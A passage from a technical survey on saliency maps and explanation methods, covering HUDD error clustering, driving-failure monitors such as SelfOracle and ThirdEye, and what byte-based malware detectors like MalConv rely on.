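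1. Run the network on a labelled test set and collect the errors.
2. Compute an LRP heat map of every internal layer for each of these images. Internal layers respond less to irrelevant detail such as the background.
3. For each layer, measure the distance between every pair of heat maps, and merge similar images into clusters step by step.
4. Keep the layer with the tightest clusters.
5. Have engineers look at a few images from each cluster and work out what they have in common.
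6. Collect new images, select those whose heat maps lie closest to the clusters, and label only these.
7. Duplicate images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, then retrain the network on these images and the original training set.

The number of images to select for cluster $C_i$ is

$$U_i = 0.3 \times N_{\text{test}} \times (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \frac{|C_i|}{|C|}$$

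where $N_{\text{test}}$ is the number of test images and $|C|$ the number of errors. The factor of 0.3 reflects the budget for labelling. For traffic signs this gives $0.3 \times 12{,}631 \times 0.1835 \approx 695$ images in total, close to the 704 that the study used.

Of the six networks the study tested, five analyze faces and only one analyzes road images. The baseline column gives the higher accuracy from two procedures that label the same number of randomly chosen images. All accuracies are in percent.

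| Task | Errors | Clusters | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95 | 96.23 | 95.80 |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 88.03 | 94.41 | 92.33 |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07 | 68.13 | 66.73 |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99 | 75.23 | 73.83 |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12 | 97.04 | 96.67 |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65 | 93.03 | 92.73 |

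HUDD greatly reduces the number of images to inspect. Five images from each of the 20 traffic-sign clusters make 100, or 4.3 percent of the errors. HUDD helps much less with retraining. Retraining on the images it selected raised traffic-sign accuracy by 11.38 points, but random selection raised it by 11.08, so the heat maps account for only 0.30 points, or about 38 of the 12,631 test images. HUDD's largest advantage over random selection was 2.08 points, in recognizing whether eyes were open or closed.

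Fahmy and colleagues could check whether the clusters identify causes of errors only for simulated images, where they knew the exact angle of every head and eye. They counted a cluster as explained if its images had at most half the usual variance in some property that could cause errors, and if their average lay near a value where errors are likely. By this standard, they explained 13 of 15 clusters for gaze, 8 of 14 for open or closed eyes, and 15 of 17 for head pose.

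The criterion is lenient in places. The boundaries between gaze directions are 45 degrees apart, and a cluster's average counted as near a boundary if it was within 11.25 degrees. These zones cover half of all angles, so a cluster would meet that part of the criterion by chance half the time. For traffic signs, the study reports clusters and accuracy but does not test the causes.

The clusters are still useful for finding problems that more data would not fix. One gaze cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no label, so the remedy is to add a class. The heads in two head-pose clusters had visible white teeth, which never appeared in the training images. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that the teeth caused the errors. An engineer could test that by rendering the same heads with closed mouths.

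HUDD also misses pictures that a network classifies correctly for the wrong reason, because it clusters only the network's errors. Spectral relevance analysis includes correctly classified pictures, which is why it could find a network that recognised horses by a source tag.

HUDD also needs access to the network's internal layers. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), which uses HUDD as its baseline, notes that companies often buy finished networks that they cannot modify, which rules out LRP. Comparing heat maps also takes a lot of computation when layers have thousands of neurons. Where HUDD can be used, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) argues that each cluster describes a situation in which the network is likely to fail, so engineers can estimate how often that situation occurs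 and how dangerous it is.

### Spurious features on the road

In the clearest road-related example, Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately created an error by adding a coloured dot to a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO, then training YOLOv3 on the altered images. On normal test images, mean average precision fell by a relative 10.96 percent for hydrants and 12.69 percent for stop signs, while other classes were unaffected.

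When they then moved the dot well away from a hydrant, the detector could report a second hydrant in the empty background, and D-RISE attributed this detection to the dot. When they moved it inside the box, the predicted box became narrower, so the dot affected position as well as class. The average map over all hydrant detections had a bright spot in the top left corner, which could have alerted an engineer who knew nothing about the dot. Moving the dot confirms the explanation, but this was an easy test, with a single compact feature that always appeared in the same place.

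A saliency map is hard to judge when nobody knows what it should show, as in accident anticipation. Karim, Li and Qin (2021), in *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, trained a network to predict crashes from dashboard video and explained it with Grad-CAM. They recorded where 12 people looked in 100 of the videos. On average, the map's value at those points was 1.23 standard deviations above its mean, so the map tended to highlight the regions people looked at. Like Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison, this measures the map's agreement with people, not its faithfulness to the network.

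The network gave its warning 4.57 seconds before the crash on average, with an average precision of 94.02 percent. Each video lasts only 5 seconds, so the average warning came within the first half second. Gaze data cannot show whether the network picked up early signs of danger or learned some other difference between the crash videos and the rest, such as the type of camera. A saliency map could also miss a difference in overall picture quality, because such a difference has no location. A better test would be to show the network only the opening frames of each video, or crash and non-crash footage from the same cameras.

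### Detectors built on transformers

Many newer detectors replace some or all of the convolutional layers with a transformer. DETR, an early example, starts with a fixed number of learned vectors called queries, each of which can detect one object. In every layer, a query computes attention weights over the positions in the image (cross-attention) and over the other queries (self-attention). A small final network turns each query into a class and a box. Gradient maps leave out non-maximum suppression, but DETR does not need that step.

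The attention weights seem to provide a ready-made saliency map for each object. Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*, studied them in SpatialDETR, which combines images from six cameras around a car. For a pedestrian, each of the six layers concentrated on a different part of the body, with an emphasis on the lower torso and legs. Because a map from the last layer alone, the usual choice, would have left out most of this, Beemelmanns et al. combined all the layers by taking either the mean or the maximum.

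They also adapted Grad-CAM by multiplying each attention weight $A$ by the gradient of the class score $y$ with respect to it, and keeping only positive values:

$$S = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{layers}} \left( \operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}} \left( \frac{\partial y}{\partial A} \circ A \right)^{+} \right)$$

Heads are parallel sets of attention weights within a layer. Suppose a layer has one head, and a query gives a weight of 0.6 to a pedestrian's legs and 0.4 to a shadow, with gradients of 2 and −1. Raw attention gives 0.6 and 0.4, whereas the gradient version gives 1.2 and 0 because the shadow lowered the score.

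Beemelmanns and colleagues report that raw attention, combined across layers, did better than the gradient methods when they masked the highest- or lowest-scoring regions in recordings from nuScenes, a driving dataset. It also needed much less memory and time. But like VisualBackProp, raw attention leaves out the final network, so it gives one map per query, which is the same for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and every edge of the box. It also omits the influence of other queries through self-attention.

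Zhao and Chan avoid these gaps by applying ODAM to the feature maps of the CNN that provides DETR's input. The gradient then passes through all the attention layers and the final network, so ODAM can explain any single class score or coordinate.

Missed pedestrians remain hard to explain when the detector is a transformer. SpatialDETR treats a query as background if none of its class probabilities reaches a threshold, and Beemelmanns and colleagues leave such queries out of their saliency maps. An engineer who knows the pedestrian's true location could still compute the gradient of the pedestrian score for the nearest query, as *DExT* does for the nearest box.

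Saliency scores are harder to compare when a detector uses more than one kind of sensor. Wörmann and colleagues describe a detector that finds pedestrians far ahead by combining camera images with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A plain gradient depends on the units of the input, so comparing a derivative per step of pixel brightness with one per metre of distance does not show which sensor mattered more. Masking each sensor in turn and recording the change in the pedestrian's detection score puts both on the same scale. However, a detector that was never trained on empty lidar scans may react to the empty scan itself.

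## Predicting driving failures from saliency maps

HUDD and the other debugging methods need an engineer and a labelled test set. A car on the road has neither, but it can compute a saliency map for every frame. Suppose the map normally marks the lane lines, then starts to mark the trees a few seconds before the car leaves the road. A runtime monitor, which is software that watches a system as it runs, could notice the change and warn the driver or slow the car down. The map can serve this purpose without being faithful, as long as it looks different before a failure than it does in ordinary driving.

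### Learning from PilotNet's mistakes

In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error from the VisualBackProp map of the current frame. The error is the difference between PilotNet's steering angle and the recorded one. They had 54,000 frames from one front camera. An accurate PilotNet makes few large errors to learn from, so they used an undertrained one. The second network has the same design as PilotNet, and it began to learn only after they copied PilotNet's convolutional filters into it. They suggest that maps may carry less information than the original images.

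A frame counted as unsafe if the steering angle was wrong by more than five degrees. The table shows the share of unsafe frames that the second network caught when it received saliency maps and when it received camera images instead.

| Steering angle | Caught from maps | Caught from images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 degrees | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60 degrees | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90 degrees | 68% | 68% |

Maps helped most on gentle curves and not at all on the sharpest turns, where PilotNet did worst. PilotNet computes its steering angle from the image alone, so a second network could in principle work out everything in the map from the image. The advantage of maps may therefore shrink with more training data.

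Mohseni and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they do not report how often their monitor raised false alarms. This matters because a monitor that flagged every frame would catch all the unsafe ones. The network that takes saliency maps as input may have caught more errors on gentle curves partly because it predicted large errors more often. VisualBackProp also does not use PilotNet's fully connected layers, so a fault that later developed there would change neither the map nor the predicted error.

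### SelfOracle

A monitor that learns from mistakes may not recognise new kinds of mistake. It can instead model ordinary driving and treat anything unusual as a warning. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes SelfOracle, which does this with only the camera images, without using the driving network's internal workings. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learns from images of normal driving, so it rebuilds familiar scenes more accurately than unfamiliar ones. The average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels measures how unusual the scene is.

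To decide how large an error should trigger the alarm, SelfOracle fits a Gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that covers only positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. The user chooses an acceptable false alarm rate $\epsilon$, and the threshold is the value that normal errors exceed with that probability:

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1 - \epsilon)$$

Here $F(x)$ is the probability that a normal error is at most $x$. In one example from the paper, the fitted curve has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate of 392, so the mean error is 15/392, or about 0.038. Setting the threshold requires no examples of crashes. It is about 0.056 for a false alarm rate of 5 percent and about 0.065 for a rate of 1 percent.

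Stocco and Calzana ran 72 simulated drives with three steering networks in sunshine, darkness, rain, snow and fog. SelfOracle predicted 77 percent of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. It works less well when a badly trained network drives in sunshine, because the scene is familiar and SelfOracle's autoencoder raises no alarm until the car has left the road.

### ThirdEye

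Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) tried to close this gap in *ThirdEye* with a monitor that applies the same kind of threshold to saliency maps, which depend on the driving network as well as the scene. They used DAVE-2, an NVIDIA driving network with the same arrangement of convolutional layers as PilotNet.

1. Compute a SmoothGrad map for each frame from 20 noisy copies, with a noise level of 20 percent.
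2. Reduce the map to a single score.
3. Take the highest score, or the mean score, in each one-second window.
4. Fit a Gamma distribution to the window scores from normal driving and set the threshold at its 95th percentile.
5. On the road, sound the alarm whenever a window's score exceeds the threshold.

Stocco and colleagues tried three scores for step 2. One is the average brightness of the map, another is the average change since the previous frame, and the last is the error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving. For a map $h_t$ with width $W$, height $H$ and $C$ colour channels, the formulas for the average and the change are

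$$\bar h_t = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c} h_t[i,j,c], \qquad \Delta_t = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c} \big(h_t[i,j,c] - h_{t-1}[i,j,c]\big)$$

Stocco and colleagues expect maps to become fainter and more scattered before a failure, which would lower the average, yet the alarm sounds when the score is high. This would make sense if the software rescales each map to its own brightest point, because scattered attention then raises the average. The formula for the change, as written, equals $\bar h_t - \bar h_{t-1}$, so if a bright spot jumped from a lane line to a tree without changing in size, the score would be zero. A Gamma distribution covers only positive scores, so the software probably takes absolute values somewhere.

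### The 2022 results

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in Udacity's driving simulator, with the car travelling at 30 miles an hour. In 51 laps, a sound network drove in bad weather or darkness that was absent from its training data. Another 20 laps used faulty networks in sunny weather. A tool had introduced errors into their training, such as wrong labels or a poor learning rate. The car left the road 349 times by the paper's detailed count, or more than 350 according to its summary. About two thirds of these failures came from the faulty networks.

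Recall is the share of failures that a monitor predicts, and precision is the share of its alarms that precede a failure. $F_3$ combines the two:

$$F_3 = \frac{10 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{9 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F3 score weights recall much more heavily than precision, because missing a failure is worse than disturbing the driver with a false alarm. For example, a monitor with a precision of 30 percent and a recall of 90 percent scores 75, while one with those figures swapped scores 32.

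With the change score and the highest value in each window, ThirdEye had an average recall of 99 percent, a precision of 44 percent and an $F_3$ of 85. Even three seconds before a failure, its recall was 98 percent. At 30 miles an hour the car covers about 40 metres in that time, and Stocco and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator that found this was enough to avoid a failure. SelfOracle, given the same choice of window, had a recall of 86 percent, a precision of 31 percent and an $F_3$ of 57.

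For example, on one lap with a faulty network, the car missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score spiked a few seconds earlier, whereas SelfOracle's rose above its threshold only once the car had left the road and the camera image had become strange.

The overall gap between the two monitors is probably smaller than published. In the most extreme weather, the paper reports a precision of 23 percent, a recall of 87 percent and an $F_3$ of 33 for SelfOracle, but the $F_3$ formula gives about 68 for that precision and recall. Averaging over several laps can cause some discrepancy, but ThirdEye's entries are much closer to the formula's values. With 68 in place of 33, SelfOracle's overall $F_3$ would be about 69 instead of 57, still well below ThirdEye's 85.

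The monitor may predict failures mostly from how sensitive the steering is to the image as a whole, rather than from whether the sensitive pixels lie on the lane or on the trees. Scoring each map by its average brightness, which ignores where the bright pixels are, still reached an $F_3$ of 83. The autoencoder, which takes location into account, reached 85.

### When several networks disagree

If sensitivity is what matters, there are more direct ways to measure a network's uncertainty. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared ThirdEye with two of them in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. Tonella and Stocco had also worked on ThirdEye, so they had no obvious reason to treat it unfairly.

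One method is an ensemble. Engineers train $N$ copies of the driving network on the same data but from different random starting weights. They feed each camera image to all the copies and compute the variance of the steering angles $y_1, \dots, y_N$:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (y_n - \bar y)^2$$

On a familiar road, five networks might output steering angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.4. In thick fog, they might output −10, 0, 3, 5 and 12 degrees. The mean is still 2, but the variance is 51.6, because training made the networks' outputs similar on familiar images but did not constrain them on others.

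The other method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one network. It switches off a few percent of the units at random, runs the network, and repeats this 32 or more times for each image. A wide spread of outputs again counts as uncertainty.

Grewal and colleagues applied both methods to the recorded laps from the ThirdEye study, again with a threshold fitted to normal driving. The table averages the results for alarms one, two and three seconds before a failure, with precision and recall in percent.

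| Monitor | Precision | Recall | $F_3$ overall | $F_3$, extreme weather | $F_3$, milder weather | $F_3$, faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | 66 | 66 | 47 | 84 |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 75 | 92 | 76 | 57 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37 | 92 | 76 | 71 | 67 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78 | 94 | 90 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96 | 94 | 94 | 100 | 90 | 93 |

ThirdEye did best on faulty networks, where it clearly beat SelfOracle. Those networks drove in ordinary sunshine, so the result supports the original argument for looking inside the network. But the ensemble of five did better still on them, and it beat ThirdEye by a wide margin in bad weather. The ensemble's main limitation was that its $F_3$ fell from 96 one second before a failure to 80 three seconds before.

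Grewal and colleagues had to train new networks for the ensemble, and they kept only those that drove several laps without trouble. They tested the ensemble on existing recordings of the faulty networks driving. It therefore seems to have measured how much the working networks disagreed about what the camera saw, not how uncertain the faulty network was. It may have predicted those failures because the car was already in an unusual position on the road. In its original test, ThirdEye computed maps from the faulty networks themselves.

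### What a precision of 24 percent means

At a precision of 24 percent, 76 of every 100 alarms are false, meaning that no failure follows. The ensemble of five gives 22 false alarms per hundred.

On a real road both figures would be much worse, because failures are much rarer there than in a test designed to cause them. A threshold at the 95th percentile means that 5 percent of one-second windows in normal driving trigger the alarm, or about three false alarms a minute. If the car failed once an hour, ThirdEye would sound about 180 false alarms for every failure, and a driver would soon ignore it. Grewal and colleagues set the ensemble's threshold at the 99.9th percentile, which allows about one false alarm every 17 minutes. They also tried stricter thresholds for ThirdEye, but they reported each monitor at the setting that gave it the best results, which for ThirdEye was the 95th percentile.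 Choosing settings on the test data somewhat inflates the results for every monitor in the table.

ThirdEye's overall $F_3$ was 85 in 2022 and 66 in 2024, but the scores are not directly comparable. The original study treated 15 frames as one second, although the recordings came from different computers and had different frame rates. Fifteen frames would last 1.5 seconds at 10 frames a second and half a second at 30. Grewal and colleagues used each recording's actual frame rate. They also counted 265 failures, compared with 349 in the earlier study. SelfOracle's $F_3$ rose from 57 to 75, partly because it had a stricter threshold than before, and overtook ThirdEye's.

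It is unclear how much of the drop in ThirdEye's score is due to the new window. According to one passage in the 2024 paper, the change applied to all the recordings, but according to another, it applied only to those with extreme weather. ThirdEye's score fell most in milder weather, from 80 to 47. Comparing monitors within the 2024 study is more reliable than comparing results across the two studies, because all the monitors in the 2024 study were tested on the same windows.

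### The cost of a map for every frame

ThirdEye was also about 105 times slower than the ensembles. On a CPU, the ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, the ensemble of 50 took 17.7 and SelfOracle took 12.8. If the factor of 105 refers to the smallest ensemble, ThirdEye needed about 260 milliseconds, or nearly eight frames of video at 30 frames per second. Stocco and colleagues had preferred saliency maps partly because they expected uncertainty estimates to be too slow for use on the road.

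SmoothGrad is slow because each map requires 20 forward and 20 backward passes through the network. The ensemble of five requires only five forward passes, which can run at the same time. By that count, ThirdEye should be perhaps ten times slower than the ensemble, so much of the difference probably comes from the software and could be reduced. A map that is faster to compute, such as VisualBackProp's, would also help, but none of these studies tested one with ThirdEye's alarm.

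An ensemble requires training every copy of the network and keeping them all in the car's memory. This is easy for DAVE-2, since each copy takes up about 4.7 megabytes, but it would be much harder for a driving network with billions of weights.

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, warn that ThirdEye may require too much computation to be adopted in cars with small onboard computers. Their own monitor needs only one extra run of the driving network. It mirrors the camera image, which should change only the sign of the steering angle. If the network outputs 5 degrees for the original and −2 for the mirror image, the monitor records an inconsistency of 3 degrees. Other versions darken or blur the image slightly, which should leave the angle unchanged. On a small physical car, the best versions identified up to 65 percent of anomalies in the surroundings, such as fog, and all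 of those caused by faulty networks. In simulation, the corresponding figures were 54 and 88 percent.

### What newer monitors read

Recent monitors mostly use the driving system's outputs rather than its responses to pixels. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) use positions, speeds and turning rates to find near misses in simulated drives, then alter those moments slightly to see whether a crash follows. Their tool, Foresee, exposed 38 percent more failures than a version that chose the moments with SelfOracle. Foresee is designed for testing before release, so this result does not show how well such data would warn of failures on the road.

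*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) monitors Baidu Apollo, a driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. The monitor uses the messages these modules produced over the last five frames, such as the list of detected obstacles and the planned path, to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. Each estimate takes 2.49 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. In simulation, the monitor warned of all 25 collisions in a highway scenario, with a median warning time of 4.2 seconds, and 98 of 99 at an intersection, with a median of 2.8 seconds.

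False alarms remain a problem. With a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5 percent of safe frames, only 37.3 percent of the highway drives with a warning ended in a collision. The monitor had learned to predict three seconds ahead, but the median highway warning came earlier than that, so at least half of these warnings began on frames that the test data labelled as safe. Cheng and colleagues compared their monitor with two safety rules and an autoencoder, but not with ThirdEye.

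*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether reading a network's internal values helps predict its failures. It compares monitors that read these values with monitors that do not, for two networks: LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes, and VAD, which plans the car's path. The monitors that did not read internal values had a higher AUROC for both networks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. For LaneSegNet, the monitor using only the network's outputs reached 0.825, compared with 0.780 for the one reading internal values. For VAD, the monitor using the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, compared with 0.868 for the one reading internal values.

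Advani did not test saliency maps, and a gradient contains information that a list of internal values does not show directly. But given the result, an engineer should first build a monitor from the outputs and the car's motion, then add the map's scores and measure the improvement. The saliency monitors have not been tested this way. Mohseni and colleagues compared maps only with camera images, and Grewal and colleagues compared whole monitors without combining them. On present evidence, there is little reason to compute saliency maps just to trigger an alarm, except perhaps where a network may be faulty and an ensemble would take too much computation.

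A saliency map can still accompany an alarm triggered by something else. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes BADAS-2.0, a transformer that predicts collisions from dashboard video and shows the driver's surroundings with a heat map of the danger. The heat map comes from attention weights, not gradients, so it needs no backward pass. Frames closer to the alert count more, each about 1.65 times as much as the one before. The developers score the maps against danger regions marked in 1,894 clips, where a random point would fall inside the region 11.5 percent of the time. This score measures whether the map points at the danger, which is useful to a driver, but a map could do that even if the model raised the alert for another reason.

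## What malware detectors rely on

A person can easily see whether a saliency map of a road scene highlights the pedestrian. Malware detectors, however, often receive a program as a long row of numbers, so a person has to work out which parts of the program the highlighted numbers represent before the map can explain anything.

### From a score to a part of the program

Engineers feed programs to CNNs in three main ways. One is to pass in the raw bytes. MalConv, which Raff and colleagues designed for Windows programs, works this way. According to *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019), MalConv takes the first 2 megabytes of a file, pads shorter files with a special symbol, and uses a lookup table to convert each byte to a vector with eight coordinates. Convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers then compute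 the probability that the file is malware.

Engineers can also give a detector the program's instructions in order. DAMD, a detector for Android apps, takes a sequence of instruction types, such as "invoke-virtual" and "const-string", instead of bytes. Engineers can also convert the file into a greyscale image, which any standard image classifier can process. Each byte becomes one pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and the pixels fill the image row by row.

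A Windows program starts with headers, which hold information that the operating system needs to load the file. Sections follow. The .text section usually holds the code, and others hold data or resources such as icons. An analyst traces a saliency map of raw bytes back to these parts in the following steps.

1. Combine the scores for the coordinates of each byte's vector into one score per byte.
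2. Parse the file to find the header field or section that contains each high-scoring byte.
3. If the byte lies in code, disassemble the code to find the instruction and function.
4. Add up the scores within each field, function or section.

Steps 1 and 4 affect the result. With integrated gradients, all scores add up to the change in output. Summing over the eight coordinates preserves that total, while averaging divides it by eight. Adding up the scores of a whole section can also hide its influence. If half of the code contributes +5 and the other half −4.9, the total is only 0.1.

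In a grey picture, the position of a pixel gives the position of its byte. If the picture is 512 pixels wide, the pixel in row 10 and column 20, counting from zero, is byte 10 × 512 + 20 = 5,140. Grad-CAM's cells are harder to trace back to bytes because they are coarse. A 256-kilobyte file drawn 512 pixels wide has 512 rows, so if the last feature maps measure 7 by 7, each cell covers a square of about 73 by 73 pixels. That square corresponds to 73 separate runs of 73 bytes, scattered over about 37,000 bytes of the file.

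### Why intuitions about images fail

When a program's bytes are shown as grey pixels, two nearly identical shades can stand for opposite instructions, whereas making a pixel in a photograph slightly brighter changes little. In machine code for Intel-type processors, byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and byte 117 "jump if not equal". In text, the same two bytes are the letters t and u.

Unlike neighbouring pixels in a photograph, which usually belong to the same object, neighbouring bytes in a program file may belong to unrelated header fields. Related bytes can also be far apart, as when a header field holds the address of code hundreds of kilobytes away. Drawing the file as an image also places bytes next to each other that are not adjacent in the file. Byte 5,140 lies directly below byte 4,628 in an image 512 pixels wide, but below byte 4,884 in one 256 pixels wide.

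Black roughly represents "nothing" in a photograph, but zero bytes don't in a file. When Demetrio and colleagues gave MalConv a file made up entirely of zero bytes, its output was a 20 percent probability of malware. They therefore chose an empty file, which consists only of padding symbols, as the baseline for integrated gradients.

An analyst can't judge a saliency map of a file's bytes by eye. This removes one danger of image maps, since the viewer can't be misled into trusting the map by a familiar outline. But when the analyst disassembles a marked region, it usually contains something that could pass for a reason for the detector's decision, so a wrong map may look as convincing as a right one.

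### MalConv and the file header

Demetrio and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a public version of MalConv with a 1-megabyte input and added up the scores for each component of a malware file. The code section had a large effect on the output, but the headers that describe the program to Windows had a larger one. Some high-scoring bytes were in the DOS header, a remnant of an older operating system. Modern Windows uses only two values from it, and the rest is the same in every program.

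They conclude that MalConv learned a spurious correlation between the form of the header and the label. The scores for the DOS header are weaker evidence for this than they look. A byte that every program shares can't help to separate malware from harmless files. It can still receive part of the score because it differs from the padding in the empty file used as the baseline. In the paper's summary, they also claim that the network learns nothing meaningful from the code and data sections, which is hard to reconcile with the large effect of the code.

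Altering a file and checking whether the detector's verdict changes provides better evidence. An attacker can't freely rewrite a malicious program's code, because the program has to keep working, but can alter header bytes that the operating system ignores. If a detector is sensitive to those bytes, its verdict can change while the program's behaviour stays the same. Most of the malware that Demetrio and colleagues modified in this way escaped MalConv. They add that the changes would not fool a human expert, who can replace the altered header with a normal one. A defender could do the same automatically before running the detector. However, changes chosen to mislead a network show what it is sensitive to, which may be more than what it relies on for ordinary files.

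Researchers still use MalConv as a test detector. *Phantomware* (2026) trained it with only five samples of a new malware family at a time, alongside many samples of other families. Across 57 families, MalConv missed 10.5 percent of the new variants. Newer detectors also take raw bytes. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) report 98.35 percent accuracy for one such detector, a transformer. Neither figure shows whether the detector relies on the code or the header.

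### What a deeper network learned

Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, examined a similar network with five convolutional layers, which takes the first 100 kilobytes of a file. They used GradientSHAP, which resembles integrated gradients but draws its baselines at random from real programs, here a set of 4,000 files, half of them malware. A byte that all programs share has the same value in the baseline, so it gets a score of about zero. This avoids the problem with using an empty file as the baseline.

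They merged neighbouring bytes that pushed the output in the same direction, then parsed and disassembled six files from three ransomware attacks. In the WannaCry worm, these features pushed the output towards "malware":

- a checksum field set to zero,
- the absence of the security directory, which signed programs have,
- the import and export tables of a second program hidden inside the file,
- the names of several Windows functions that the program imports.

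None of these is malicious in itself. A zero checksum is informative because much malware has an incorrect one.

The strongest evidence for "harmless" often lay in the Rich header, a block of encrypted data added only by Microsoft's linker (the tool that assembles the finished program). The block's contents are effectively random, so Coull and Gardner suspect that the network uses the position of the text after the block to detect whether the block is present. That would help because much malware is built with other tools, such as Delphi. The explanation is plausible but untested. A simple check would be to build one harmless program with two different linkers and compare the network's outputs.

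Coull and Gardner's results agree with the MalConv study more than they suggest, because the checksum, the security directory entry and the Rich header all lie near the start of the file, in or among its headers. They see a stark contrast with MalConv, whose features seemed to have little meaning, and credit their network's greater depth and larger training set. Header bytes can carry real information about who built or signed a program, but they reveal little about what it does, and many are easy to change.

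Some of the 96 filters in the first layer responded to typical instruction sequences, such as those that prepare a function call, but no such sequences were among the features GradientSHAP identified as important to the network's final output. Strong activations in one layer do not show that later layers use them, a limitation that also applies to VisualBackProp.

The role of a feature can reverse between networks of the same design. The team trained one version on 7.27 million files and two on 15.62 million, using dropout for one of those two. In the dropout version, a nonzero checksum became evidence that a file was harmless. That version was also the least accurate. Its F1 score, which gives equal weight to precision and recall, was 0.869, compared with 0.943 for the version trained on fewer files.

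### Malware drawn as pictures

Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025), in *Through the Static*, rebuilt six published CNNs that sort pictures of malware into families. All the files are malicious, so a map can show what distinguishes one family from another but not what makes a program malware. The researchers used Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. HiResCAM does the same calculation as ODAM, the method for object detectors, but without the blur and the ReLU. The researchers averaged the 7 by 7 maps of all the files in each family, then looked up which parts of the program files matched the brightest areas.

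For the Elkern family, one bright area matched the file header and another the resources section, which contained text typical of programs built with Delphi. This fits the suspicion that networks recognise the tools used to build a program. For the Vtflooder family, the bright area fell between two sections, and no clear reason was found. In a third example, the bright area lay at the end of a packed section, which holds compressed content, just before a stretch of denser data. The file contained a repeated pattern of the byte 255 there. The paper's text assigns this example to the Expiro family, but the figure's caption assigns it to Elkern, so it is unclear which family the pattern identifies.

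These checks are more useful than a map alone, because they give an analyst something to look for in other files. But the researchers examined only bright areas, and with such coarse cells, a dark area might also contain text or patterns typical of the family. For the AntiFW family, DenseNet121 and ResNet50 mostly used the top of the picture and EfficientNetB0 used a different area, even though all three were at least 94 percent accurate on the dataset. So one network's map can't establish which part of the file defines a family.

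Some claims that saliency maps match the code are weaker still. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which Grad-CAM often highlighted meaningful parts of a program, such as the header, code and resources. Those parts make up much of a typical program, so almost any map would highlight at least one of them.

Brosolo and colleagues also tested their maps by blacking out the regions that two CNNs rarely used and training a transformer on what was left. With HiResCAM masks, accuracy rose from 90.7 to as much as 95.4 percent on one dataset and from 92.7 to as much as 93.3 percent on another. With Grad-CAM masks, it fell slightly on two of the three datasets. This suggests the HiResCAM masks kept the useful regions. However, the shape of a mask made from one family's average map is itself a clue to the family, like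 the bird-shaped holes in remove-and-retrain tests.

### Six methods on four security systems

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compares six explanation methods to find out which suit security work. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and LRP use the network's weights. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need only its outputs, so they work with any model. LIME and SHAP change the input at random many times and fit a linear model to the resulting outputs. LEMNA, designed for security, instead fits a mixture of linear models and favours similar scores for neighbouring features.

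They applied the methods to four systems, of which only DAMD is a CNN.

| System | Task | Network | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Fully connected | Permissions, function calls and other properties of an app | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | Fully connected | 135 properties of a document | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Android malware | CNN | Sequence of instructions | 94.9% |
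| VulDeePecker | Vulnerable source code | Recurrent | 50 pieces of code, such as names and brackets | 90.8% |

Warnecke and colleagues judged the explanations by six criteria. Descriptive accuracy is the usual removal test, which records the network's score for the original class $c$ without the $k$ highest-scoring features:

$$\mathrm{DA}_k = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_c$$

For DAMD, they replaced instructions with one that does nothing.

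Sparsity matters because an analyst can inspect only a few features. The test scales all scores to between −1 and 1 and measures the share that lies close to zero. With $h$ as the distribution of the scores,

$$\mathrm{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(x)\, dx$$

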